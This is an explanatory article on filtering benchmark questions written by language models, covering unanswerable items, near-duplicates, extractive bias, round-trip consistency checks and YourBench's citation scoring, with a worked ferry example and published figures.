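# Quality control for benchmark questions written by language models: unanswerable questions, near-duplicates and extractive bias

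## What makes a generated question usable as a test item

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers score competing systems. Each item in a question-answering benchmark pairs a question with an answer key, the reference answer that a person or program uses to mark the system's reply. People used to write these items by hand. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) reports that the crowdworkers who wrote the new questions for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset, earned $10.50 an hour and had seven minutes for each paragraph. Language models now write many items, because the models are cheap and because organisations often want to test a system on their own documents, for which nobody has written questions.

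Generated questions have three common problems. The source text may not answer the question, the set may repeat the same question in different words, or most of the questions may be answerable by copying a fact from a single sentence. Any of these makes the score a worse measure of what the developer wants to test. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues* (2026), a benchmark of how well systems remember long group conversations, gives a good working standard: the developer should be able to attribute a wrong answer to the system rather than to the question.

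### From documents to scores

A common use of generated questions is to test retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches passages from a document collection and a language model answers from them. Roucher builds such a test with working code in *RAG Evaluation*, a tutorial for the model-hosting company Hugging Face, and most generated benchmarks are built the same way.

1. A program splits the documents into passages, here of up to 2,000 characters, with an overlap of 200 characters between neighbours.
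2. It draws passages at random and puts each one into a prompt for the generator model, the language model that writes the items. The prompt asks for one factual question and its answer, in the style of a search query, and forbids phrases such as "according to the passage".
3. A filter, meaning an automatic check, keeps or discards each item.
4. The system under test answers the surviving questions. A judge model compares each answer with the key on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the system's score.

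*RAG Evaluation* filters the questions with three further prompts, each of which produces a rating from 1 to 5. The ratings cover how unambiguously a reader could answer the question from the passage, how useful a user would find the question, and how well it makes sense on its own. An item needs at least a 4 on all three. Roucher expects the filter to remove about half of the items and so advises generating more than 200 to end up with about 100. Using the same model to write and rate the questions is convenient, but the model may not detect its own mistakes.

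*RAGalyst* (2025) has one model ask a question in the role of a user and a second model answer it in the role of a subject expert, before a filter checks the pair. *Enoki* (2026), a project on detecting false statements by language models, has its filter choose a reason for every rejection from a short list, which includes questions with no basis in the text, questions that give away their answer, and questions that refer to "the passage". Developers can count these reasons to learn what the generator model is doing wrong.

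Some filters check very little. In *Empirical Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Saad, Borrelli and colleagues (2026) compared seven small open models on 498 corporate sustainability reports. They cut the reports into 258,590 overlapping passages of 1,000 characters, sampled 300, and had a small model called qwen3 write a question from each passage and then an answer from the same passage. Their filter kept the 284 pairs in which the question and the answer were both longer than ten characters. A length check catches empty or broken output, but it cannot catch any of the three faults. The share of questions discarded, 5% here and about half in Roucher's tutorial, therefore depends more on the filter than on the quality of the questions.

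Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used one of the more careful checks in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, adding human annotators after the automatic filter. Native speakers of nine languages answered the questions without seeing the answer key, using a search engine if they needed one. A question was kept only if both annotators' answers matched the key. This is slow, but it tests whether people can answer the question as it will be put to a system.

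### Why a test forgives less than a training set

Developers also use generated questions as training data, where they can tolerate a fair number of bad ones. Each training example changes a model's parameters slightly, and errors partly cancel if they are scattered. The developer can then measure the trained model on a clean test. When the questions are used as a test, every item has the same fixed weight in the score, and nobody checks that score against a better measure.

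The contrast does not extend to reinforcement learning, where a model earns a reward when its answer matches the key. Each training question is then used to score answers, as a test item is, but thousands of times. How much error a dataset can tolerate depends on whether its answer keys are used for scoring. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a strict filter for training questions. The filter removed a question when a model judged the key invalid, when the model preferred another common answer to the key, and when both answers or neither fitted the question. A question was also considered suspect when a weak model did better on it than a strong one, because a plausible but wrong key often produces that pattern.

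### Five items on one passage

An invented passage makes the faults easier to see.

> The harbour ferry at Kellan Point carried 41,000 passengers in 2019. The operator withdrew it in March 2020 and ran a bus around the bay instead. The ferry came back in May 2022 with a new boat that holds 60 people; the old one held 95. Fares have not changed. A second boat is on order.

| Type of item | Question | Answer key |
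|---|---|---|
| Sound | How many fewer people than its predecessor does the 2022 Kellan Point ferry hold? | 35 |
| Unanswerable | Why did the operator withdraw the Kellan Point ferry in March 2020? | Because of the pandemic |
| Dependent on the passage | What does the author say next, after describing the new boat? | Fares have not changed |
| Near-duplicate | By how much did the capacity of the Kellan Point ferry drop when service resumed in 2022? | By 35 people |
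| Copied wording | How many passengers did the harbour ferry at Kellan Point carry in 2019? | 41,000 |

A question is answerable if it has a definite answer that follows from the text the item relies on, without outside knowledge. The question about the withdrawal is unanswerable because the passage gives a date but no reason, and the generator model supplied a reason from outside knowledge about March 2020. The answer key may be true, which makes the fault hard to spot. One way to look for such items is to test round-trip consistency, which means checking whether a model given the passage and the question returns the answer from which the question was made.

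The question about what the author says next can be answered in some tests but not in others. It has a clear answer in a reading exam, where the passage is on the page. A RAG system receives only the question and has to find the passage first, and nothing in the question indicates that the passage is about a ferry. For that system, the item is as unanswerable as the one about the withdrawal. *RAG Evaluation* gives the example "What is the name of the function used in this guide?" *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (2026), a benchmark on biological discovery, screens out phrases like "based on the text" because they turn a test of knowledge into a reading exercise.

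A model may also be able to answer an item without its text. *GACC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models compress long documents, therefore requires that the full source lead to a correct answer and that the question alone not do so. The conversation-memory benchmark gives each question and its answer options, without the conversation, to four leading models, and drops the item if most of them pick the right answer with high confidence. The question about the ferry's withdrawal would probably fail this check too, since a model would guess the pandemic without seeing the passage.

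Near-duplicates are items that ask for the same fact or the same reasoning, in the same or different words. The two questions about the ferry's capacity are each sound, but together they give one subtraction twice the weight of anything else in the passage. A hundred items with many such pairs provide less evidence than a hundred distinct ones. Jiang and colleagues allowed only one question for each Wikipedia entry, to keep the set varied, but made an exception for reversed pairs such as "What is the capital of Lombardy?" and "Which region has Milan as its capital?" Both questions rest on one fact, but they kept both because a model may answer correctly in one direction and fail in the other. Of their 2,147 items, 642 fall under this exception. Whether such pairs are duplicates depends on what the test is for, which a filter cannot determine from wording or topic alone.

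The passenger count question is extractive, meaning that its answer can be copied directly from the source passage. It also takes nearly all its words from the sentence that holds the answer, so a search for matching words will find it. The question is fine as a single item, but a set has extractive bias when it contains too many such questions relative to those that need inference or several parts of a text. Generator models seem prone to this bias. In *Investigating Answerability of LLMs for Long-Form Question Answering* (Bhat, Meng and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT rated the questions it had written from Wikipedia passages and put 79.3% of them in the classes that need less than a paragraph of text. That is only a hint, since a question about one sentence can still need inference, and the model was again rating its own questions.

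Generated questions can have faults other than these three. Jiang and colleagues, for instance, also required that an answer stay true over time. A question about whether Kellan Point has a second boat on order would be answerable and unique, but it would be useless within a year or two because its answer would be out of date.

### Questions made unanswerable on purpose

Some benchmarks contain unanswerable questions by design, and these should be distinguished from accidental ones. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reports that question-answering datasets before SQuAD 2.0 contained some unanswerable questions, mostly as noise, and that systems could usually detect them because the text offered no plausible answer. To make the task harder, Rajpurkar and colleagues had crowdworkers write 53,775 questions that stayed on the paragraph's topic but that the paragraph did not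 answer. Each paragraph also had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions "a 1937 treaty prohibiting the hunting of right and gray whales" and, soon after, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph never gives, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act is the plausible wrong answer.

Deliberately and accidentally unanswerable questions differ in their answer keys. In SQuAD 2.0, a system that declines to answer a deliberately unanswerable question scores 1, and any other response scores 0. When a question is unanswerable by accident, the key contains an answer, so a system that correctly declines scores 0.

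SQuAD 2.0 was hard when it appeared. The best system scored 66.3 on F1 (word overlap with the answer key, out of 100), compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that always declined to answer. *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension* (2023) notes that language models had by then passed the human score on these questions, though naturally occurring unanswerable questions in other datasets remained difficult. The data is still in use. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) draws on it for 800 pairs of questions, each with one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same paragraph.

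Questions deliberately written to be unanswerable can still have an answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of their unanswerable questions and found that 7 had an answer in the text. A system that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong.

### What faulty items do to a score

Suppose that a share *u* of the items are faulty in the accidental sense. Let *a* be a system's accuracy on the sound items, and let *g* be the rate at which its answers match the key on the faulty ones. Then

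measured accuracy = (1 − *u*)*a* + *ug*

If *g* is the same for every system, unanswerable questions shift the scores and multiply the gaps between systems by 1 − *u*, but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when *g* differs between systems. For example, a careful system might have *a* = 0.90 and decline whenever the text has no answer, so that *g* = 0, while a guesser has *a* = 0.88 and *g* = 0.3.

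| Share of faulty items (*u*) | Careful system | Guesser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 88.0% |
| 0.05 | 85.5% | 85.1% |
| 0.10 | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| 0.15 | 76.5% | 79.3% |

The worse system scores higher than the better one once *u* exceeds 6.25%. Making the benchmark larger reduces the random error in the scores, but it doesn't reduce the distortion if the same share of items is faulty.

A *g* of 0.3 seems realistic only because wrong answers cluster instead of being random. In the SQuAD 2.0 experiments, about half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions, for both systems and people, exactly matched the tempting answer that the crowdworker had marked. A generator model that invents a key for a question without an answer may well choose the same tempting answer as the systems later tested on that question. The match should be closest when the system under test is the generator model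 itself.

In the sustainability benchmark, the small qwen3 model wrote the items, competed among the seven systems and served as the judge. It came first on factual correctness, which compares answers with the key, at 0.449 against 0.427 for the runner-up. It came fifth on faithfulness, which compares answers with the retrieved text and ignores the key. A high *g* would produce this pattern. If a tenth of the keys were faulty, an advantage of 0.22 on those items would account for the whole lead. The result does not prove that *g* is high, because the comparison used only 100 items, and qwen3 may be better at matching short factual answers or may favour its own style as judge. Saad and colleagues also advise caution about the result.

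### How clean are human benchmarks?

Generated questions need a fair standard of comparison, and human-written ones are far from perfect. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples of fifteen established benchmarks to produce what they call platinum benchmarks, on which a perfect score should be possible. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected by hand every one that at least one model got wrong. They report problems in up to 30% of examples in three reading-comprehension datasets with human-written questions, though their own counts go slightly higher. From samples of 250 questions each, they removed 66 in HotpotQA, 86 (34%) in SQuAD 2.0 and 41 in DROP.

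Few of these faults resemble the ferry example. Most came from open-ended questions with more correct answers than a key could list. Some SQuAD 2.0 questions were nonsense, a by-product of making questions unanswerable on purpose. For example, a crowdworker produced "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" by replacing "is" with "isn't" in an older question. On the SQuAD 2.0 sample, the models averaged 56.2 errors each before the cleaning and 9.9 after it, so about four in five apparent model errors were due to faults in the benchmark. The counts are a lower bound because the method misses any faulty question on which every model agrees with the key (*g* = 1 for every model in the formula).

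Many benchmark developers do not report checking for such problems. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, surveyed 39 papers from 2013 to 2025 that released multiple-choice benchmarks. Of these papers, 23% reported no quality control, and 49% did not compare the quality of their data with that of other datasets. Developers may run checks that they do not report, so 23% is an upper limit on the share that did no quality control. Several of the papers that reported none used questions from human exams, which the developers assumed were good.

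Balepur and colleagues also tested whether flawed items change model rankings. They ran ten models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and used language models to flag badly written items using a 19-rule rubric from education research. Dropping the items that broke two or more rules moved models by up to two places. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. Dropping the same number of items at random changed the order less. The flags are imperfect, since the best judge model agreed only moderately with human annotators. Removing items that were already online, or that a model could solve through a shortcut using only the answer options, changed no model's rank.

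## Round-trip consistency: Google's 2019 filter for unanswerable questions

Many filters for generated questions derive from a method for producing training data. Alberti, Andor and colleagues at Google Research wanted millions of questions for training question-answering models, far more than people could write. In *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019), they had a second model answer each generated question from its passage, and kept the question only if this answer matched the one the generator had started from. The check needs no human reviewer, which probably explains why so many developers have adopted it.

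### From answer to question and back

The pipeline starts with an answer and produces the question afterwards.

1. An answer-extraction model reads a passage *C* and picks a span of words, *A*, that would make a good answer.
2. A question-generation model reads *C* and *A* and writes a question, *Q*.
3. A question-answering model, the checker, reads *C* and *Q* but not *A*, and picks its own answer span, *A′*.
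4. A program keeps the item if *A′* = *A* and discards it otherwise.

The extraction model estimates p(*a* | *c*), the probability of an answer *a* given a passage *c*. The question generator estimates p(*q* | *c*, *a*), the probability of a question *q* given the passage and answer, and the checker estimates p(*a* | *c*, *q*). Alberti and colleagues built all three from BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, and trained them on human-written questions.

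The extraction model gives every span of up to 32 word pieces a score *f* and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(*a* | *c*) = exp *f*(*a*, *c*) / Σ exp *f*(*a″*, *c*)

The sum runs over all candidate spans. The checker uses the same kind of formula, with the question as an extra input, but scores the start and end of a span separately. This works when a question has one answer. Without a question, a passage usually has several acceptable answers, and separate scoring could join the start of one to the end of another. The extraction model therefore scores the two ends together. The program draws *A* at random from the ten most probable spans and takes the checker's best span as *A′*.

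Alberti and colleagues illustrate the steps with a baseball passage that states "in 1903, boston participated in the first modern world series". The extraction model selects "1903", the generator produces the question "when did the red sox first go to the world series", and the checker returns "1903". The two answers match, so the program keeps the item.

The question would still be a poor test question. The passage describes the first *modern* World Series, but the question leaves out "modern". A reader who has only this sentence cannot rule out that Boston played in an earlier series, and also has to know that "Boston" means the Red Sox. The answer key is right because the club dates only from 1901, but the reader would need outside knowledge to know that. The checker can answer 1903 without resolving these ambiguities, because the sentence contains no other date.

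### What the hand check found

Alberti and colleagues took 8 million passages from the Wikipedia text in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches. For each passage they generated one question with models trained on SQuAD 2.0 and another with models trained on Natural Questions. The round-trip check kept 2.4 million (30%) of the SQuAD-style questions and 3.2 million (40%) of the search-style ones.

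They then inspected 90 items by hand and judged 39% of the 46 retained items correct, against 16% of the 44 discarded ones. At a retention rate of 30%, those percentages imply roughly the following counts per 1,000 generated questions.

| | Correct | Faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 117 | 183 | 300 |
| Discarded | 112 | 588 | 700 |
| All | 229 | 771 | 1,000 |

About 23% of all the questions would be correct, and the filter would discard roughly half of those. Although it detects faulty questions with 84% precision and 76% recall, most of the questions it keeps are still faulty, because the generator wrote more than three faulty questions for every correct one. At the 40% retention rate, about 25% of all questions would be correct, and the filter would discard 38% of them.

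These estimates are very rough because the samples are so small. The 95% confidence interval for the share of correct items is about 26% to 54% among the kept items and 8% to 29% among the discarded ones, so the filter could be losing between a quarter and nearly three quarters of the correct questions. Alberti and colleagues also do not say how many of the 90 items came from each set of models, so 30% may be the wrong retention rate to use.

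The retained questions were good enough for training. Alberti and colleagues trained BERT on 3 million SQuAD-style items before training it on the human-written ones, and exact match (the share of answers identical to the key) on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 78.7% to 80.1%. Adding the search-style items raised it to 81.2%. Filtered questions also gave better results than unfiltered ones. The group made some of the 3 million items unanswerable on purpose by pairing a generated question with a different passage from the same Wikipedia page. The retained questions would be unusable as a test, however, because about 61% of them would be faulty.

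### When both models make the same mistake

Round-trip consistency measures whether two models give the same answer, which they can do even when the question is bad. On the figures above, about 24% of the faulty questions pass. Some of these may be clumsy questions whose answer is still easy to find. Chance can explain very few, because a passage of 512 word pieces contains thousands of possible spans and two random guesses would almost never match. A more likely cause is that the generator and the checker started from the same model and were trained on the same human-written questions, so they tend to make the same errors on a passage.

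*PAQ* (Lewis, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from a collection of 65 million generated questions, all of which had passed a stricter version of the check. One question asks how many jerseys the basketball player Mitch Richmond has in the NBA, and its answer key is "2", which was his jersey number. In a sample of 50 questions, Lewis and colleagues found that 16% confused similar entities or misread a phrase like this. Their generator and checker were different models, but both were trained on Natural Questions.

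The risk is greater when the same model writes and answers the questions. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues had GPT-4 write passages, questions and answers, then answer each question again without seeing its earlier answer. They kept the items on which the two answers matched as extra training data. On CovidQA, a dataset about the COVID-19 pandemic, this check raised exact match from 30.8% to 31.9% with one example in the prompt, but lowered it from 31.2% to 30.8% with two. On PolicyQA, a dataset about privacy policies, it lowered the score in both settings. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the unfiltered questions were more varied. A third dataset had only nine test questions, too few to tell whether the check helped.

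The 2019 method had a safeguard that is lost when GPT-4 writes answers in its own words. A model that can only copy spans could not have produced the key "Because of the pandemic" for the Kellan Point ferry, because the passage does not contain those words. GPT-4 can produce it, and may well give the same reason when asked again.

### When the checker cannot answer a sound question

A sound question also fails the check if it is too hard for the checker. The program detects only that *A′* differs from *A*, which can happen because the question is bad or because the checker is weak. Shakeri, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues (2020) raised this objection in *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems*, noting that items that are difficult for the filtering model may be of high quality.

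Puri, Spring and colleagues (2020) give some idea of the size of the loss in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*. In one experiment, they generated questions from answers that people had chosen for SQuAD, so badly chosen answers could not cause failures. The check still removed 18,162 of 42,472 questions, or 43%. Some of these must have been bad questions, but the original BERT-Large reached only 76.5% exact match when trained on the remaining questions, compared with 79.0% when trained on all of them. A better pretrained model of similar size gained slightly from the filter, from 83.4% to 84.0%.

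A stronger checker should reject fewer sound questions, and the evidence partly supports this. In another experiment, a checker with 1.2 billion parameters kept 184,992 questions, while one with 345 million kept 144,322. The larger set was also better for training. But BERT-Large, which is about the size of the smaller checker, kept 177,712. Retention counts alone don't show whether the additional questions are sound.

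To recover lost answers, Puri and colleagues generated two questions for each answer and checked them separately. From 42,472 human-chosen answers, they obtained 47,772 questions that passed. The pass rate was about 56%, compared with 57% with one question per answer, so the gain came from having twice as many attempts. A second question may recover an answer because its wording is easier, but the harder wording still fails. If both questions pass, the program keeps both, so the set contains two questions with the same answer from the same passage. This does little harm in training, but a benchmark built this way would contain many near-duplicates.

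Shakeri and colleagues dropped the checker altogether. Their best generator writes several question-answer pairs for a passage, and they rank the pairs by the probability that the generator assigned to the words of the answer:

score = Σ log p(*aᵢ* | *c*, *q*)

Here *aᵢ* is the *i*-th word piece of the answer, and the program keeps the highest-scoring pairs. This avoids running a second model, but it probably doesn't remove the bias against hard questions, because the score is highest when the answer is easy to predict. The score also favours short answers, since each extra word piece adds a negative term to the sum.

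### Why the survivors tend to be extractive

The span-based answer step makes every question extractive. The 2019 pipeline could not have generated the sound ferry question, because its answer, 35, is not in the passage. Shakeri and colleagues' generator could write any answer, but they discarded the 10% to 15% of pairs whose answer did not occur in the passage.

Current generators can write questions that require inference, but the checker can still filter them out. Suppose that 60 of 100 sound questions are extractive and 40 need inference, and that the checker answers 90% of the extractive questions correctly but only half of the others. Then 54 extractive questions and 20 inferential ones survive, which raises the extractive share from 60% to 73%. Among extractive questions, the filter can also favour those that repeat the passage's wording over those that rephrase it.

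Liu, Wei and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Asking Questions the Human Way* with their system, ACS-QG. The system generates up to 20 questions from a sentence by varying the answer, the style of question and the part of the sentence that the question mentions. It then keeps only the items that pass two checks. In the first, an entailment check, a classifier trained on SQuAD 2.0 decides whether the question and answer fit the passage. This gives some protection against questions that only lead the checker to the expected words. The second is a round trip with a softer match, which requires the F1 overlap between the checker's answer and the key to exceed 0.9.

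F1 combines precision *P*, the share of words in the checker's answer that also occur in the key, with recall *R*, the share of the key's words that the checker found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the key has three words and the checker returns all three plus one more, then *P* = 0.75, *R* = 1 and F1 = 0.86, so the item fails the 0.9 threshold. An answer that adds one word to the key passes only if the key has at least five words. Since answers in SQuAD average about three words, the threshold is close to requiring an exact match.

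Ten graduate students rated 500 items for Liu and colleagues, with three raters for each item. Multiplying the successive ratings gives an estimate that about 67% of the items from the better of the two generators were understandable, relevant to the passage and fully correct, compared with about 75% of human-written SQuAD items. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SQuAD, because the raters saw only one sentence and about a fifth of SQuAD questions need the whole paragraph. The students did not rate discarded items, so the figures do not show how much the filter helped.

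Adding the generated questions to SQuAD's training data did not improve a question-answering model. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on SQuAD could already answer most of the generated questions. They propose selecting harder ones, but note that this would require removing the question-answering model from the filter or lowering its threshold. Benchmark developers face the same trade-off, because a stricter match removes more wrong answer keys but also more hard questions.

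### Taking the passage away

A checker that reads the source passage will accept questions that make no sense without it. Lewis and colleagues therefore compared two versions of the check. In local filtering, the checker reads the question and its source passage, as in the 2019 method. In global filtering, it reads only the question and must search Wikipedia for the answer. Of 58.0 million generated questions, 31.7 million passed the local check and 14.1 million passed the global one.

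The group was building a system that answers a new question by looking up the most similar stored one, and global filtering gave much better data for this. The system's accuracy on Natural Questions was 30.6% with unfiltered questions, 34.9% after local filtering and 44.3% after global filtering. The global check is also closer to the real task in a RAG benchmark. It should remove a question like "What does the author say next, after describing the new boat?", which a local checker might answer correctly.

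The global checker also discards more sound questions. It answered only 46.1% of the human-written questions in Natural Questions and 53.1% of those in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. If it does about as well on sound generated questions, it discards roughly half of them. Lewis and colleagues note that generated questions can be easier, for example because they are less ambiguous, so the true loss may be smaller.

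In *PROMPTAGATOR*, Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) filtered queries by ranking documents instead of comparing answers. They wanted to train retrievers, the models that find passages for a query, from no more than eight human examples per task. A large language model wrote eight queries for each document, and the group trained a first retriever on all of these pairs. They then used that retriever as the filter, keeping a query only if its source document ranked first. They also tried accepting lower ranks, but requiring first place worked best.

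Filtering improved the final retriever on 8 of 11 datasets, by 2.5 points on average on a 100-point measure of ranking quality, even though the model used for filtering was trained on the same noisy data. Dai and colleagues inspected the removed queries and found that most were either so general that they matched many documents or contained invented details unrelated to the source. They also found good queries that had been removed because the first retriever ranked another document higher, which can easily happen when several documents cover the same fact.

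Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) apply the same rule in *ARES*, a tool for evaluating RAG systems. They discard a generated question unless a similarity search returns its source passage as the top result. They use the remaining questions as training data for the judge models that later score RAG systems, not as test items.

The retrieval rule is a poor test of answerability. The question about why the operator withdrew the Kellan Point ferry names the ferry, the event and the month, so a retriever would probably find the right passage, even though the passage gives no reason. Using the rule to select test questions would also favour the retriever that served as the filter, because the test would keep only questions for which that retriever ranked the source passage first. Similar retrievers would probably benefit too. Questions that borrow their wording from the passage would pass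 more easily, which would add to extractive bias.

### Which versions benchmark developers still use

Recent benchmarks mostly still answer each question again, but they use a language model to compare the answers instead of requiring an exact match. In *RAGRouter-Bench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for choosing between different kinds of RAG system, a model answers each generated question from its supporting passages alone, and a judge model decides whether this answer means the same as the reference answer. Because the answer no longer has to be a span of text, the benchmark can include questions that ask for a summary of several documents.

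Wang and colleagues also remove questions that are too easy. They discard a question meant to need several documents if any one of them is enough to answer it, and any question the model can answer without a document. These rules work against the round trip's tendency to keep easy questions, but they still lose sound questions that the model fails to answer from the right passages. Of 7,444 generated questions, 3,414 (46%) survived. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 and agreed with the automatic decisions in 94% of cases, but this figure does not separate bad questions kept from good ones discarded.

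*The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a benchmark of judgement in long tasks, uses a stricter version. Each question offers two candidates. Four judge models see the full record of the task, and a question stays only if all four choose the candidate labelled as correct. An earlier filter removes questions that all four judges answer correctly from the two candidates alone. Of 1,809 proposed questions, 729 passed the earlier filter and 502 passed both. Requiring unanimity makes a shared mistake less likely, but it can also remove sound questions that are difficult. If each judge had a 90% chance of answering a sound question correctly, and their errors were independent, only 66% of such questions would pass.

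Requiring unanimity also limits what the questions can measure. All four judges answer every released question correctly when given the full record, so a better model cannot outscore them under the same conditions. The filter has removed any question that only the better model could have answered. Every benchmark with a round-trip filter has a milder form of this limit. It matters less when the system under test has a harder task than the checker had, such as finding the passage first.

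*BoolQuestions* (2024), which tests whether retrievers understand "and", "or" and "not", uses a much weaker check called cyclic consistency. A model judges whether the passage contains the answer to the question, but nobody compares that answer with a key. The developers generated 500 questions of each type from MS MARCO, a collection of web search queries. The filter kept 469 "or" questions, 354 "and" questions and 328 "not" questions. The "and" and "not" questions may have been faulty more often, or they may have been harder for the model to verify. Either way, the filter raised the share of "or" questions from a third to 41%.

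Other developers write the preference for extractive answers into the instructions. *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2025), a benchmark for RAG over documents, filters questions about a single passage with a prompt to reject answers "not directly extractable from the text". This is a sensible guard against invented answer keys, but a model that follows it literally would also reject the ferry question, which requires subtraction.

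Comparing models of different strength can help keep hard questions. The training pipeline in *Beam Model Technical Report* keeps a question if a strong model's success rate exceeds a weak model's by at least 12.5 percentage points, or if the weak model never succeeds. The pipeline can therefore keep a question that the strong model answers correctly in only one of eight attempts, whereas a single round trip would usually discard it. The rule also admits questions that neither model ever gets right. Some of those will have a wrong answer key, so the pipeline needs its separate check of the keys.

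## YourBench: checking citations and removing similar questions

Unlike a round-trip check, the filter in YourBench, an open-source system from Hugging Face, does not need a model that can answer the questions. A program looks for the generator's quotations in the source text, then merges similar questions. *Yourbench* (Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues, 2025) presents the system as a way to build reliable benchmarks from a user's own documents with no human annotation. Its human review and comparison with an established benchmark give some evidence of how well this works.

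### From a document to a set of questions

1. A converter turns web pages, PDFs and Word files into plain text, and a vision model describes any images in words.
2. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, writes a short summary of the whole document.
3. A program splits the document into passages at points where the topic seems to change. To find these points, it computes an embedding of each sentence, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Once a passage has reached a minimum length, the program ends it if the next sentence is too different from the last one or would make the passage too long.
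4. Several generator models each receive the title, the summary and a passage, and write questions with answer keys. They must support every answer with citations, which are word-for-word quotations from the passage.
5. The first filter discards items whose citations do not match the passage.
6. The second filter groups similar questions and keeps one from each group.

The summary supplies context that a single passage may lack. For example, if the passage is only "The operator withdrew it in March 2020", the generator needs the summary to write a question that names the Kellan Point ferry. The prompt limits the generator to content from the passage and forbids phrases such as "according to the document". It also offers ten types of question, including factual, analytical and counterfactual.

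For questions that need several parts of a document, the program joins randomly drawn passages. This is simple, but the passages may be unrelated. If one describes a ferry's capacity and another the harbour's drainage, the generator has to force a connection or ask about only one.

Shashidhar and colleagues also state the goal as an optimisation problem. From all the questions that one could ask about a document, they want the set *Q* that minimises

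α|*Q*| + β*L*(uncovered) + γ*L*(uniform)

The first term penalises a large set of questions, the second penalises parts of the document that no question covers, and the third penalises questions that are too alike. The constants α, β and γ weight these penalties. Every question must also be verifiably answerable from the document, even if relaxing this requirement would reduce the penalties. Finding the best set is impractical, so YourBench approximates it with prompts and filters. One of these filters, the citation check, is meant to enforce answerability.

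### How the program scores a quotation

Models often change a word or a comma when they quote, so YourBench accepts approximate matches. It scores a citation *c* against a passage *P* as follows:

PartialRatio(*c*, *P*) = max 100 × 2·LCS(*c*, *s*) / (|*c*| + |*s*|)

The maximum runs over every continuous stretch of text *s* in the passage, and |*c*| and |*s*| are lengths in characters. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the largest number of characters that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. An exact quotation scores 100. The score of an item with *n* citations is their average:

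item score = [PartialRatio(*c*₁, *P*) + … + PartialRatio(*cₙ*, *P*)] / *n*

An item without citations scores 0. YourBench sets the threshold at 0.85, or 85 on the 100-point scale.

Suppose a generator is given the Kellan Point passage and writes the question "In which month did the operator withdraw the ferry?" Its answer key is "March", and its citation is "The operator withdrew it in March 2020". The quotation has 38 characters and matches the passage exactly, so it scores 100 × 76/76 = 100.

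Now suppose the generator gets the month wrong, giving the key "April" and citing "The operator withdrew it in April 2020". The citation shares 34 characters with the true sentence: the 28 before the month, the "r" in the month, and the 5 after it. The score is 100 × 68/76 = 89.5, so the item passes with a false quotation and a wrong answer key.

Shashidhar and colleagues give two versions of the formula, and the outcome depends on which one is used. The second version counts only the longest unbroken run of matching characters, which is 28 characters here, so the item scores 73.7 and fails. But this version also lowers the score for harmless slips. If a generator writes "the old boat held 95" where the passage has "the old one held 95", the citation scores 87 under the first version and 40 under the second. Neither version distinguishes important word changes from harmless ones.

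Averaging makes the check even more lenient. If an item has three citations and two are exact, the item passes if the third scores at least 55. If it has seven and six are exact, it passes even if the seventh matches nothing. Very short citations also pass easily, since a citation of only "2020" scores 100 on any passage containing that year.

### A real quotation with a wrong answer

A more basic limitation is that the item score is calculated only from the citations and the passage, not from the question or the answer. If a developer swapped the answer keys of two items from the same passage, both scores would stay the same.

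The program checks only that a cited sentence exists, so even the unanswerable ferry question can score 100. For the key "Because of the pandemic", a generator can cite "The operator withdrew it in March 2020", which is a real sentence about the right event but doesn't say why it happened.

All five ferry items in the earlier table could pass the citation check, because each has a relevant sentence to quote. Even for the question about what the author says next, the generator would quote "Fares have not changed". On the YourBench website, the developers promise to "ensure questions are answerable from source material through citation validation". To establish this, the check would have to test whether the quotation supports the answer, as the entailment classifier in ACS-QG is meant to do.

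The check is still useful for the narrower purpose of removing items with invented evidence and many items based only on the document summary, since the generator would have difficulty finding a matching quotation in the passage for those. It needs no model and takes almost no compute. Human reviewers can also use the citations to find the relevant text. Asking for quotations may improve the questions before filtering, if it makes the generator search for evidence first, but this improvement would come from the prompt, not the filter.

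Users of the released software should check that the filters run. The download page for version 0.9.0, Hugging Face's *Dynamic Evaluation Set Generation with Large Language Models*, lists citation scoring and deduplication as built-in features. The page's minimal configuration has five steps, from reading the documents to preparing the test, but none is named as a filter.

### Whether quotations favour extractive questions

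Requiring a quotation for every answer could plausibly increase extractive bias, because the easiest way for a generator to comply is to write a question whose answer appears in a single sentence and quote that sentence. This is an inference about how generators respond to the rule. Comparing questions written with and without the rule would test the inference directly.

Unlike the 2019 round trip, the filter itself does not require an extractive answer. The sound question about the ferry passes if the generator quotes the two capacities. Quotations are less able to support an inference when the evidence is spread over a long text or is the absence of something from it. For example, the answer to whether the passage explains the ferry's withdrawal is definitely no, but the generator has no sentence to quote as evidence.

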